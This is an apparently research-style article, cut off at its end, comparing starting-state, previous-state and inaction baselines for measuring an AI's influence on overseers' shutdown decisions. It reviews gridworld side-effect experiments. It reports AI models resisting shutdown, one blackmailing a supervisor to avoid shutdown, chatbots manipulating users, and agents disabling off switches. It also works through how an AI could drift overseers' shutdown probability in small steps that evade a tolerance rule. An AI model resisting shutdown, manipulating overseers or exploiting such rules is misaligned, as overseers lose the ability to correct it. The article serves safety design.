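# Stepwise versus initial-state baselines for an AI's effect on overseers' shutdown decisions

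## What does it mean to measure an AI's effect on a shutdown decision against a baseline?

An AI system that carries out tasks on its own usually has overseers, people with the right to stop it, such as the engineers of the company that runs it or the user at the keyboard. Their right to order a shutdown protects them against faults in the system, as long as the system stops when they give the order and has not arranged matters so that they never give it. To check whether an AI has influenced its overseers' decision, we compare the probability of a shutdown order with a baseline, the probability without the AI's influence. There are several ways to choose this baseline, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same conduct.

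### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its standard form in *Corrigibility*, their word for an AI's readiness to accept correction. They imagined a system with a shutdown button and listed five requirements. The system should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. Any further systems it builds should also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise it should do its task. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, condensed the list to shutting down when the button is pressed, not trying to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursuing goals competently.

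The shutdown button needs protecting because an AI that maximises a score can gain by influencing whether its overseers press it. Suppose the AI expects 10 points for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down on request. If it leaves its overseers alone, they will press the button with probability 0.30, so its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Sending a reassuring message would lower that probability to 0.10, but the effort would reduce the score for finishing to 9. The expected score would then be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the AI sends the message. Raising the score for shutdown to 20 reverses the incentive. Leaving the overseers alone then yields 13, while spending the same effort to raise the probability of shutdown to 0.50 yields 14.5. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, the AI will give up some of its task score to prevent shutdown when the reward for shutting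 down is too low, and to provoke it when the reward is too high.

Banning an AI from causing a shutdown is more disputed than banning it from preventing one. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) leaves out the ban on causing shutdown because he does not assume that an AI does wrong by encouraging shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. An AI that reports a dangerous fault in itself makes a shutdown order more likely, and most overseers would want the report. Some rules therefore count only reductions in the probability of shutdown.

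Experiments so far have mostly tested whether an AI obeys a shutdown order. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts a shutdown request into an agent's context mid-task, lets the agent verify the request's signature, and records the response. Thorstad reviews an earlier test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When a Google DeepMind team told three leading models how to shut down, the resistance disappeared, so at least some of it probably came from unclear instructions.

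In tests of this kind the experimenters give the shutdown order themselves, so the tests can't show whether the AI would have changed its chances of receiving one. Another experiment that Thorstad recounts comes closer to testing this. Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. Blackmail is easy to recognise as improper influence, but ordinary conversation is harder to judge.

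### A chatbot and its users

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses the running example of a future, highly competent chatbot whose training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can keep a conversation going by ignoring the user's request to stop, for instance by opening a new chat window, or by shaping the conversation so that the user never asks. Carey and Everitt consider the user to be in control only if the chatbot follows instructions fully and does "not inappropriately influence" the decision to disengage.

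In the formal model, half of all users value the conversation and half do not. Without manipulation, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they do not value the conversation. Manipulation reverses this, so only the users who value it ask the chatbot to stop. Continuing is worth +1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who does not, and stopping is worth 0 to either. A chatbot that obeys without manipulating users therefore gives the average user +1/2. One that manipulates users and then obeys just as faithfully gives −1/2, because it stops for the users who value the conversation and continues with those who do not.

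In the model, half of the users ask the chatbot to stop when it doesn't manipulate them, and the other half ask it to stop when it does. The overall probability of a stop request is 0.5 in both cases, even though manipulation reverses every user's decision. An average over all the people who might have been the overseers can therefore hide the chatbot's influence completely. A probability of shutdown can reveal influence only if it describes particular overseers, with the values and information they actually have.

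Carey and Everitt separated proper from improper influence without a baseline, by requiring the AI to ensure that its user is "vigilant", meaning that the user requests shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse for them, in expectation, than stopping it. This requirement addresses the central question of whether people are making the right decision, but it is hard to apply because the definition contains the user's true utility function. As Carey and Everitt point out, designers who had that function could simply build an AI to maximise it. A baseline rule needs only an estimate of how likely the overseers are to order shutdown and a reference value for that estimate, not a judgment about which decision would be correct.

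### Why the rule needs a counterfactual

Nearly everything a working AI does can change what its overseers think of it. A correct result makes them more comfortable with leaving it on, while a slow or clumsy result, or an honest warning about a bug, makes them less comfortable. A rule against every action that affects the shutdown decision would therefore forbid the AI from working. Overseers also change their minds for reasons unconnected with the AI, such as a budget meeting or a news report about another company's system. Knowing that they have become less inclined to shut the AI down is therefore not enough to determine how much of the change the AI caused.

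Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of attempts to build AI that changes the world as little as possible, break such a rule into three parts. It needs a "default world" for comparison, a measure of how far the actual world departs from it, and a model that predicts the effects of actions. Where the rule is meant to cover the whole world, the measure is a serious difficulty in itself, since any action rearranges vast numbers of atoms and only a few of the changes matter to people. For shutdown decisions the measure can be one number. Let p be the shutdown probability: the probability that the overseers would order shutdown if someone asked them at a given step. The influence attributed to the AI is then

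deviation = distance between p and its baseline.

Estimating p still takes work, because the overseers may never be asked the question it concerns. It also matters whose estimate the rule uses. In Thornley's framework, the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so a rule built on them would rely on the AI to forecast its overseers' decisions accurately.

The older definitions already contain a comparison of this kind. Thornley's agent can choose Leave, in which case it expects the button to be pressed with probability g. It can also choose Prevent, which lowers that probability to some f below g, or Cause, which raises it to some h above g. "Prevent" and "cause" are thus defined relative to g, the probability of a press when the AI leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues likewise compared a manipulative action with a "default" action under which the press is more likely. They cautioned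 that an agent could lower the probability of a press below the default without manipulation. For example, it might take extra care to make sure that a new subagent accepts correction, which might help convince the programmers that the agent itself does. Distance from a baseline therefore measures how much an AI has influenced a decision, but not whether it did so legitimately.

### Penalties and lexical priority

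Designers also have to decide what the deviation counts against. The common answer comes from research on side effects, the unintended damage an AI does to its surroundings while performing a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the AI a total reward at each step of

r − β · d,

where r is the task reward, d the deviation from the baseline, and β a weight that the designers choose. The formula deliberately allows trades. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it saves only a little time, but a robot asked for an omelette should break the eggs.

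With shutdown decisions, the same flexibility lets task reward offset influence on the overseers' judgement. Suppose one plan earns 5 points and leaves p at its baseline, while another earns 9 points and moves p by 0.10. The second plan wins 7 to 5 when β = 20 but loses 4 to 5 when β = 50. A plan that earned 20 points for the same influence would win even at β = 50, by 15 to 5. For any finite weight the designers choose, a large enough task reward will exceed the penalty.

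Lexical priority prevents an AI from trading a higher requirement for gains on a lower one, because the lower one counts only once the higher one is met. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a shutdown instruction should have this priority over an AI's other tasks. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive quantity, however small, add up to more than any other quantity. To make evading shutdown impermissible however much the AI would gain from it, Benavoli and colleagues give up that property and use utilities that an agent compares level by level. Ordinary numbers can still work if the task reward has a known ceiling. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, assumes such a ceiling and sets the weights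 on safety far enough apart that task reward can never make up for a loss in safety.

When lexical priority is applied to influence, the AI first discards every action whose deviation exceeds a tolerance, the largest deviation that the rule permits. It then picks the most rewarding of the remaining actions. A tolerance of zero would rule out almost every action, because work affects the people who watch it.

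Soares and colleagues raised an objection to penalties that also applies to a filter. An AI with a reason to mislead its programmers keeps that reason after they add a penalty for deception, and the penalty gives it an incentive to look for ways of affecting their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition. They compared adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element. Under lexical priority, the AI can no longer accept a penalty in exchange for influence, but it still gains from any influence that the definition leaves out. The baseline is part of that definition, and the choice of baseline matters more here than under a penalty because no amount of task reward can override the result of the comparison.

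### Four baselines

Thornley's agent picks Leave, Prevent or Cause at a single moment, so g is the obvious baseline. An AI that works through a long task takes many actions, each of which may shift p a little, so its designers have two choices to make. The first is whether to fix the baseline at the start of the episode or reset it after every action. The second is whether to use a value p actually had or a forecast of the value p would have now if the AI had done nothing.

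"Doing nothing" needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues assume an action, the no-op, that has the same effect as switching the AI off for one time step. For a system that communicates in text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty message.

| | Actual past value of p | Counterfactual present value of p |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed baseline** (set at the start of the episode) | *Starting-state baseline*: the value of p when the episode began | *Initial inaction baseline*: the value p would have now had the AI done nothing since the episode began |
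| **Rolling baseline** (resets after each action) | *Previous-state baseline*: the actual value of p one step ago | *Stepwise inaction baseline*: the value p would have now had the AI done nothing instead of its last action |

Krakovna and colleagues defined three of the four baselines for the state of an AI's whole environment, whereas this table applies them only to p. The closest match in the literature to the fourth, the previous-state baseline, is a penalty Naiff and Goel describe, which measures impact relative to the previous time step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) writes both inaction baselines as the state that results from following a policy of inaction. The two formulas differ only in whether the inaction begins at the first state of the episode or at the previous state. The stepwise version therefore keeps all the AI's earlier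 actions and replaces only the latest with a no-op.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes that, in its simulated environments, a starting-state baseline takes no computation, while an inaction baseline requires a full simulation of what would have happened. If chance plays a part, that simulation gives a range of possible outcomes. For p, the starting-state baseline (left-hand column) requires a record of earlier measurements, and the inaction baseline (right-hand column) requires a forecast of how people would behave. The forecast makes it possible to exclude changes in p that would have happened without the AI.

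### The running case

An example makes the baselines easier to compare. An AI system works on a project for an episode of 20 steps, and an evaluator measures p after each step. At the start p = 0.30. If the AI does nothing, p does not change. That is a simplification, since real overseers might lose patience with an idle assistant, but it ensures that every change in p comes from something the AI did.

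In step 1 the AI sends its overseers a favourable progress report, and p falls from 0.30 to 0.28. The starting-state baseline is the value of p at the start, and the previous-state baseline is its value one step earlier. The initial inaction baseline is the value p would have now if the AI had done nothing from the start, and the stepwise inaction baseline is the value it would have if the AI had replaced only this report with a no-op. All four baselines are 0.30, so each gives a deviation of 0.02.

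After the first step they can differ. All four differ in the following example, which temporarily relaxes the simplifying assumption. During step 2, a news story about a failure elsewhere raises p by 0.05, whatever the AI does. In the same step the AI sends another favourable report, which lowers p by 0.01. The evaluator now measures 0.28 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.32.

| Baseline | How the value arises | Baseline value | Deviation of the actual p (0.32) |
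|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | p at the start | 0.30 | 0.02 above |
| Initial inaction | 0.30 plus the news story | 0.35 | 0.03 below |
| Previous-state | p after step 1 | 0.28 | 0.04 above |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.28 plus the news story | 0.33 | 0.01 below |

The initial inaction baseline gives the combined effect of both reports, 0.03, and the stepwise inaction baseline gives the effect of the latest report alone, 0.01. Measurements against the two baselines from the record combine the AI's effect with that of the news story, and both make the overseers appear to have moved towards shutdown.

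Without the news story, p after step 2 is 0.27. Both fixed baselines are 0.30, which gives a deviation of 0.03, and both rolling baselines are 0.28, which gives a deviation of 0.01. If p doesn't change when the AI does nothing, the deviation depends only on whether the baseline is fixed or rolling, not on whether it is a record or a forecast.

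## What did experiments on side-effect penalties show about baselines?

In the running case, the AI behaved the same way under all four baselines, and only the measurement of its influence changed. But an AI penalised for deviating from a baseline has a reason to change its behaviour. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers studied this effect by testing side-effect penalties in gridworlds, simple simulated environments where an agent moves from square to square. They found that a penalty with a fixed baseline can lead an agent to do damage that it rarely did without a penalty. Agents penalised relative to the stepwise inaction baseline avoided this damage in the same tests.

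### Baseline and deviation measure

In the reward formula r − β · d, the deviation d depends on a baseline state and on how the current state's distance from it is measured. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind varied the two separately to find out which faults each one causes.

They compared three measures. Unreachability is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, and it takes its highest value, 1, when the agent can never return. Relative reachability covers every state of the environment and averages how much reachability the agent has lost compared with the baseline:

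d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0),

where R(x, s) is the reachability of s from x. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the third measure, attainable utility. It uses a set of reward functions unrelated to the task and compares how much of each reward the agent could earn from the current state and from the baseline.

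An example from Krakovna and colleagues shows that the same measure can give different results with different baselines. A room contains vases A and B, so it has four possible states: both intact, only A broken, only B broken, and both broken. The agent has broken A, so it can now reach only two of these states, by leaving B intact or breaking it. From a baseline with both vases intact, it could have reached all four, so it has lost two and d = 1/2. From a baseline with only B broken, it could have reached "only B broken" and "both broken". It has lost the first of these, so d = 1/4.

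A measure can also be discounted, so that a state counts as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.99³, or about 0.97, compared with 1 under an undiscounted measure. A decrease-only measure penalises the agent for losing options, while an absolute measure also penalises it for gaining them.

One of the gridworlds, Box, isolates the effect of the measure. A box blocks the agent's way, and on the shortest path to the goal the agent pushes it into a corner and can never retrieve it. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to a place where it can still be moved. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position, so unreachability gives both paths the maximum penalty. Under every baseline, agents with this measure pushed the box into the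 corner, while agents with relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer path.

### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents by tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state and updates it from experience. Over the first 9,000 of 10,000 training episodes, the rate of random exploration fell from 1 to 0. For the last 1,000, the agents followed what they had learned. The results are averages over 20 random seeds. For every penalty in every gridworld, they tried eight values of the penalty weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. Performance is a score that the agent never sees and that reflects what the designers want. They scaled it so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the fault under test, so a score of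 0 means that none of the eight weights prevented the fault.

The Sushi gridworld is a restaurant with a conveyor belt. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt each time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether it avoids the dish or knocks it off the belt on the way. An agent with no penalty has no reason to prefer either route, and it scored 0.8, so it left the sushi alone most of the time.

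Adding a penalty with the starting-state baseline reduced the score to 0 for both relative reachability and attainable utility. The dish exists at the start of the episode, and once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. The agent loses points for this change even though it did not cause it. Knocking the dish off the belt keeps those states reachable, so the agent does that and deprives the person of the meal. Both inaction baselines use a forecast of what would happen without the agent, which includes the person eating the sushi. The meal therefore does not count as a deviation, and all penalties with these baselines came close to the best possible score.

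Unreachability was an exception, because it did not produce interference even with the starting-state baseline. The dish has moved along the belt by the time the agent can do anything, so the agent can never restore the starting state. The penalty is therefore always 1, and a constant penalty can't affect the agent's choices. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna called this result an artefact of the gridworld and said she expects a penalty on irreversibility to cause interference in general.

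The Vase gridworld also has a conveyor belt, but here a vase breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. An agent with no penalty took the vase off, left it off and scored 0.98. Agents with the initial inaction baseline and a discounted measure of unreachability or relative reachability scored 0. They took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put it back, and it broke.

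The agent can score higher by putting the vase back after rescuing it. In an example with invented numbers, it earns 50 points for the rescue and keeps them whatever happens to the vase afterwards. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing since the start, so the agent loses 0.5 points for every later step on which the vase is intact. If it leaves the vase safe for 15 such steps, it finishes with 50 − 7.5 = 42.5 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 3 such steps, it finishes with 50 − 1.5 = 48.5.

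The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced and Krakovna and colleagues adopted in modified form, removes this gain. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. All the penalties with this baseline did well in Vase. Penalties with the starting-state baseline also did well, because the vase was intact at the start.

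| Gridworld and measure | Starting-state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: relative reachability, attainable utility | Interference | Desired behaviour | Desired behaviour |
| Sushi: unreachability | Desired behaviour | Desired behaviour | Desired behaviour |
| Vase: discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability, all absolute measures | Desired behaviour | Offsetting | Desired behaviour |
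| Vase: undiscounted unreachability, undiscounted decrease-only relative reachability | Desired behaviour | Desired behaviour | Desired behaviour |
| Vase: discounted decrease-only attainable utility | Desired behaviour | Offsetting in some runs | Desired behaviour |

The exceptions in Vase come from the measures. An agent that has rescued the vase can still break it later, so under an undiscounted decrease-only measure there is no loss to offset. With discounting, there is a small loss because the broken-vase states are a few steps further away than they would have been, and this is enough to cause offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues attributed the mixed result for attainable utility to the learning algorithm, which probably did not converge properly.

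In both gridworlds, the agent loses no task reward by interfering or offsetting. Interfering with the sushi takes no extra steps, and Vase doesn't deduct reward for the movements needed to put the vase back. Even a very small side-effect penalty can therefore decide what the agent does. The scores show which behavior each baseline encourages, but not how much task reward an agent would give up to interfere or offset. This matters less under lexical priority, where the amount of task reward lost makes no difference.

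### The off switch

The gridworld closest to the shutdown problem is Correction, from Turner and colleagues. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, but unless it disables an off switch, the episode ends after two time steps, before it can get there. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail at its task.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state and initial inaction baselines in this environment. With the starting-state baseline, agents left the switch alone under every penalty. With the initial inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under decrease-only relative reachability and decrease-only attainable utility, but not under the absolute versions or unreachability. Krakovna and colleagues note that the decrease-only versions do not fail this way in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending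 the episode.

The decrease-only versions fail because they don't penalise an agent for gaining options. If the agent does nothing, it is off two steps later and can achieve nothing more, so disabling the switch gives it a very large gain in options relative to this baseline. An absolute measure penalises that gain.

Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise inaction baseline because their method of calculating it assumed a deterministic environment, and this one was not deterministic. They referred readers to Turner and colleagues for those results. Turner and colleagues' penalty sums the absolute differences in attainable utility between an action and the no-op, divides the sum by a scaling factor and multiplies it by a weight λ. They used 30 randomly generated reward functions and set λ to 0.67. Most of the agents could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment.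 Turner and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time and ran each version in five gridworlds, including Offset (their version of Vase) and Interference, in which an agent can block a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Off switch (Correction) | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction, absolute | Passes | Passes | Passes |
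| Stepwise inaction, decrease-only | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction, absolute, looks one step ahead | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Initial inaction, absolute | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Initial inaction, decrease-only relative reachability | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Starting-state, absolute | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The other two gridworlds tested whether the agent avoided trapping a crate and bumping into a person. All the penalised agents passed both tests, and the agent without a penalty failed them. Only the agent with a stepwise inaction baseline, an absolute measure and a long enough forecast passed in all five gridworlds.

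The forecast has to run until the shutdown, as Turner and colleagues show with an example in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. At their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and being off has a value of 0. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, it secures the 250. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the value is 249. A comparison that looks only one step ahead therefore gives disabling a deviation of 1, while one that follows inaction through to the shutdown gives it 250.

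Results for the starting-state baseline conflict. Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent left the switch alone, and suggested that this was probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found that the agent disabled the switch unless the penalty weight, λ, was greater than 1. The choice of weights may explain the conflict. When λ is above 1, the penalty for ending the episode at the goal exceeds the reward for getting there, so the agent gives up on the goal and no longer gains by disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues compared their agents at λ = 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best-performing weight for each penalty, which may have been high enough to make the agent give up on the goal and therefore leave the switch alone.

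### Comparing with the current state

Neither group tested the previous-state baseline, but Alexander Turner discussed it in a comment on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted under her forum name. Another commenter had proposed comparing the agent's current state with the result of each action and with the result of doing nothing. Turner liked the idea but thought it led to "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". The agent is currently on and able to avoid shutdown, so letting someone switch it off would count as a very large change.

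The numbers from the off-switch example show how completely the baseline reverses the result.

| Baseline | Value of staying on at the baseline | Deviation if the agent accepts shutdown | Deviation if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state, in which the agent can still avoid shutdown | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Forecast of inaction up to the shutdown | 0 | 0 | 250 |

With the first baseline, the penalty gives the agent another reason to disable the switch, besides the reward for its task. The same reasoning explains the starting-state agent that disabled the switch, because it could also still avoid shutdown at the start of the episode.

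This reversal happens because the penalty measures the agent's own options. Shutdown destroys those options, so the penalty counts it as damage whenever the baseline is a time when the agent was running. A rule that measures p doesn't have this problem. Suppose p stays at 0.30 from one step to the next, and at the second step the overseers happen to give the order. The deviation from the previous-state baseline is zero, so the AI gains nothing under the rule by resisting. Turner's objection therefore applies to a penalty on attainable utility, but it is not a reason to reject a previous-state baseline for p.

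A rule on p can also miss an AI disabling its off switch. If the overseers never find out, their opinions and p stay the same, so the rule registers no influence. The absolute attainable-utility penalty does penalize disabling the switch when its forecast is long enough. Because a rule on p protects only the overseers' decision, designers need a separate requirement that the AI obey that decision.

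### Work since 2020

The gridworld results are now at least six years old, and later researchers have mostly adopted one of the baselines without comparing them again. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted his group's results and reported that attainable utility preservation also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live and die by fixed rules. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose the stepwise inaction baseline because of the earlier arguments for it. They trained agents in six gridworlds to rescue people trapped in vats without smashing empty ones, and compared learning methods, reward terms and weights, but not baselines. They also penalised only decreases, as in the version of the penalty under which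 Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its off switch. Their gridworlds had no off switch, so the experiments could not test for this weakness.

Similar penalties have since been applied to language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use a stepwise baseline, comparing each action of a language-model agent with a cautious default action in the same situation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects without such a baseline. It describes a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks, in which an effect counts as damage if the user had not authorised it. Such effects occurred in 15.2% of runs.

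Krakovna has since come to see the offsetting in Vase as a fault in the task reward, which the agent gets once for rescuing the vase, whatever happens to it afterwards. In the example above, putting the vase back meant 12 fewer steps with an intact vase and saved 6 points in penalties. If the agent earned 1 point for each step with the vase intact, it would lose 12 points by putting the vase back and save only 6, so it would leave the vase off the belt. Krakovna explained on AXRP that the agent in the first version of Vase moved the vase on and off the belt repeatedly to collect the reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back.

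By 2021 she no longer recommended the stepwise inaction baseline, because it discourages all offsetting and some offsetting is desirable. The Vase results are unchanged, but her change of mind weakens the case for treating them as proof that the stepwise baseline is better.

### From gridworlds to overseers

None of these gridworlds contains an overseer whose decision the agent could influence, so there is no p to measure. The person in Sushi eats whatever reaches the end of the belt. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, one person paces back and forth and another stands in the path of a pallet. The off switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it, regardless of what the agent has done before. The claim that the same faults would appear in a rule about shutdown decisions rests on analogy, and no experiment described here has tested it.

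The argument has some force because interference and offsetting follow from the comparison itself, whether d describes a gridworld object or a probability. If a news story raises p, an AI with a starting-state baseline can reduce its deviation by calming the overseers down, just as the agent in Sushi reduced its penalty by removing the dish. To do this, the AI must be able to predict and change p. This was easy for the gridworld agents. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen after a no-op, and most of Turner and colleagues' agents planned with one. An AI with a poor model of its overseers might misjudge both the baseline and the effect of trying to return to it.

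Inaction is also harder to define outside a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the stepwise baseline is a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. Similarly, an assistant that stops responding in the middle of a job could alarm its overseers. The forecast probability of shutdown under inaction would then be high, so ordinary work would appear to reduce it.

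Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise inaction baseline to allow for how other agents, including humans, respond to the AI's actions. After each action, the baseline restarts from a world that includes those responses. This is convenient when the penalty concerns vases and crates. But a rule about shutdown decisions has to protect the overseers' response to the AI, and under the stepwise baseline each change in that response becomes part of the starting point for the next comparison.

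## How does a rolling baseline let gradual influence become the new normal?

Because a rolling baseline absorbs each change as it happens, an AI can greatly change its overseers' shutdown decisions without a large deviation at any step. How much it can change them depends on how the rule treats small deviations and on whether an effect keeps growing after the AI's action ends. The derivations below use the baselines' definitions and invented numbers, not results from a published experiment.

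### Twenty small pushes

Suppose that in the running case, where p starts at 0.30, each of the AI's 20 actions lowers p by 0.01. The actions might be progress reports that each dwell a little on the good news. After step 20, p is 0.10, so the overseers are a third as likely to order a shutdown as they were at the start.

Suppose also that the AI follows a rule with lexical priority, a rolling baseline and a tolerance of 0.02. It discards any action that would move p by more than 0.02 in one step.

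| After step | p | Rolling baseline | Deviation from it | Fixed baseline | Deviation from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

All 20 actions pass, because each uses only half the tolerance. With a fixed baseline and a tolerance of 0.05, two and a half times as wide, the first five actions pass, but the sixth fails because it would bring the deviation to 0.06. The AI must then do something else, and p can't fall below 0.25.

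The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes similar patterns, in which a situation can prompt a series of decisions that serve a person's large-scale, ongoing concerns very badly, even when the person lacks no relevant information. In the drift case, the rule correctly lets each action pass, but together the actions remove two thirds of the chance of shutdown that the designers wanted to protect.

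The largest possible drift is easy to calculate. Let ε be the tolerance and T the number of steps. If p doesn't change by itself, each step can move it by at most ε, so

total drift ≤ T × ε.

With ε = 0.02 and T = 20, the limit is 0.40, which is more than p's starting value of 0.30. An AI that lowered p by the full tolerance at every step would bring it to zero in 15 steps.

An AI may have a reason to use the full tolerance. Consider the AI that expects 10 points for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down on request. Its expected score is 10 − 6p, so it gains 0.06 points each time it lowers p by 0.01. If it can send either of two equally useful reports, one that lowers p by 0.01 and one that lowers it by 0.02, it sends the second.

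The limit also depends on what counts as a step. A message that lowers p by 0.10 fails the test, but an AI that can split it into five messages that each lower p by 0.02 can send them all. Halving the length of a step without changing ε doubles the drift allowed over a given period.

They could lower the tolerance instead. To keep the drift within 0.05, ε has to be 0.0025 over 20 steps and 0.00005 over 1,000 steps. Effects that small are hard to measure. If the evaluator estimates p by simulating the overseers' decision n times and counting the shutdown orders, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.30, reducing this to 0.05 takes 84 simulations, and reducing it to 0.0025 takes 33,600, even if the simulation is a perfect copy of the overseers.

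A fixed baseline limits drift only within an episode. If each week starts a new episode and resets the baseline, a tolerance of 0.05 allows p to fall by 0.05 a week, from 0.30 to zero in six weeks. Across episodes, the fixed baseline therefore acts as a rolling baseline with weekly steps.

Some drift is justified, however, because overseers who have watched an AI do 20 tasks correctly should be less inclined to shut it down. A rolling baseline lets their trust grow, whereas the fixed baseline would stop an honest AI at step 6 just as it stops a manipulative one. The stepwise inaction baseline, as Turner and colleagues describe it, assumes that the environment keeps readjusting in response to the agent's actions. Applied to overseers, this means their current opinion is a sound starting point no matter how they formed it. That is reasonable after 20 accurate reports but not after 20 slanted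 ones, and p can fall by the same amount in both cases.

### The price of drift under a penalty

A rule that subtracts a penalty from the task reward can penalize even small pushes. The size of that penalty depends on whether it grows in proportion to the deviation or faster. Net influence is the final displacement of p from the baseline, and gross influence is the sum of the sizes of all the separate pushes. In the drift case both are 0.20, because every push goes the same way. If the AI lowered p by 0.05 and then raised it by 0.05, the net influence would be zero and the gross influence 0.10.

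A linear absolute penalty with a rolling baseline is proportional to gross influence. Before multiplication by the weight β, twenty pushes of 0.01 produce a total penalty of 0.20, the same as one push of 0.20. Dividing a push into smaller ones can never reduce the penalty, because |a + b| is at most |a| + |b| for any two numbers (the triangle inequality).

A squared penalty is much smaller for many small pushes than for one large push of the same total size. Twenty pushes of 0.01 add up to a penalty of 20 × 0.01² = 0.002, while one push of 0.20 has a penalty of 0.20² = 0.04. In general, n equal pushes that add up to D have a total penalty of D²/n, so the AI can make the total arbitrarily small by taking more steps.

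The next table shows how each rule affects an AI with β = 50. Reducing p from 0.30 to 0.10 raises its expected score by 1.2 points, from 8.2 to 9.4.

| Rule with a rolling baseline | 20 pushes of 0.01 | One push of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | Costs 10 points | Costs 10 points |
| Squared penalty | Costs 0.1 points | Costs 2 points |
| Tolerance of 0.02 | All pass at no cost | Fails |

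Under the linear penalty, the AI loses points whether it pushes its overseers once or 20 times. Under the squared penalty, it loses points by pushing once but gains 1.1 points by pushing 20 times. With a tolerance, pushing 20 times gains it the full 1.2 points.

The main penalties in the side-effect research are linear, so they still apply to drift of this simple kind. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, gives an example with a robot on a grid. The robot is rewarded for standing on a blue button and receives a stepwise penalty when a move changes how much reward it could get from a red one. When Armstrong adds up the penalties along a route, most of the terms cancel. The total depends on the robot's nearest and furthest distances from the red button, and dividing the route into more steps would not reduce it.

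Naiff and Goel describe a penalty from 2022 that cancels even more completely. At each step, it adds any increase in the agent's distance from the baseline since the previous step and subtracts any decrease, so the total depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. An AI would receive a penalty of 0.20 for the drift in p, but returning p to 0.30 would bring the total back to zero.

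A linear penalty with a fixed baseline gives a much larger total than any of these, because it penalises the AI for its whole accumulated deviation at every step. In the drift case the total is 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.20 = 2.10, over ten times the rolling total. This repetition led to offsetting in Vase, but it is arguably useful for influence on overseers, because it penalises a lasting change in their opinion more than a brief one.

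### Why a lexical rule needs a tolerance

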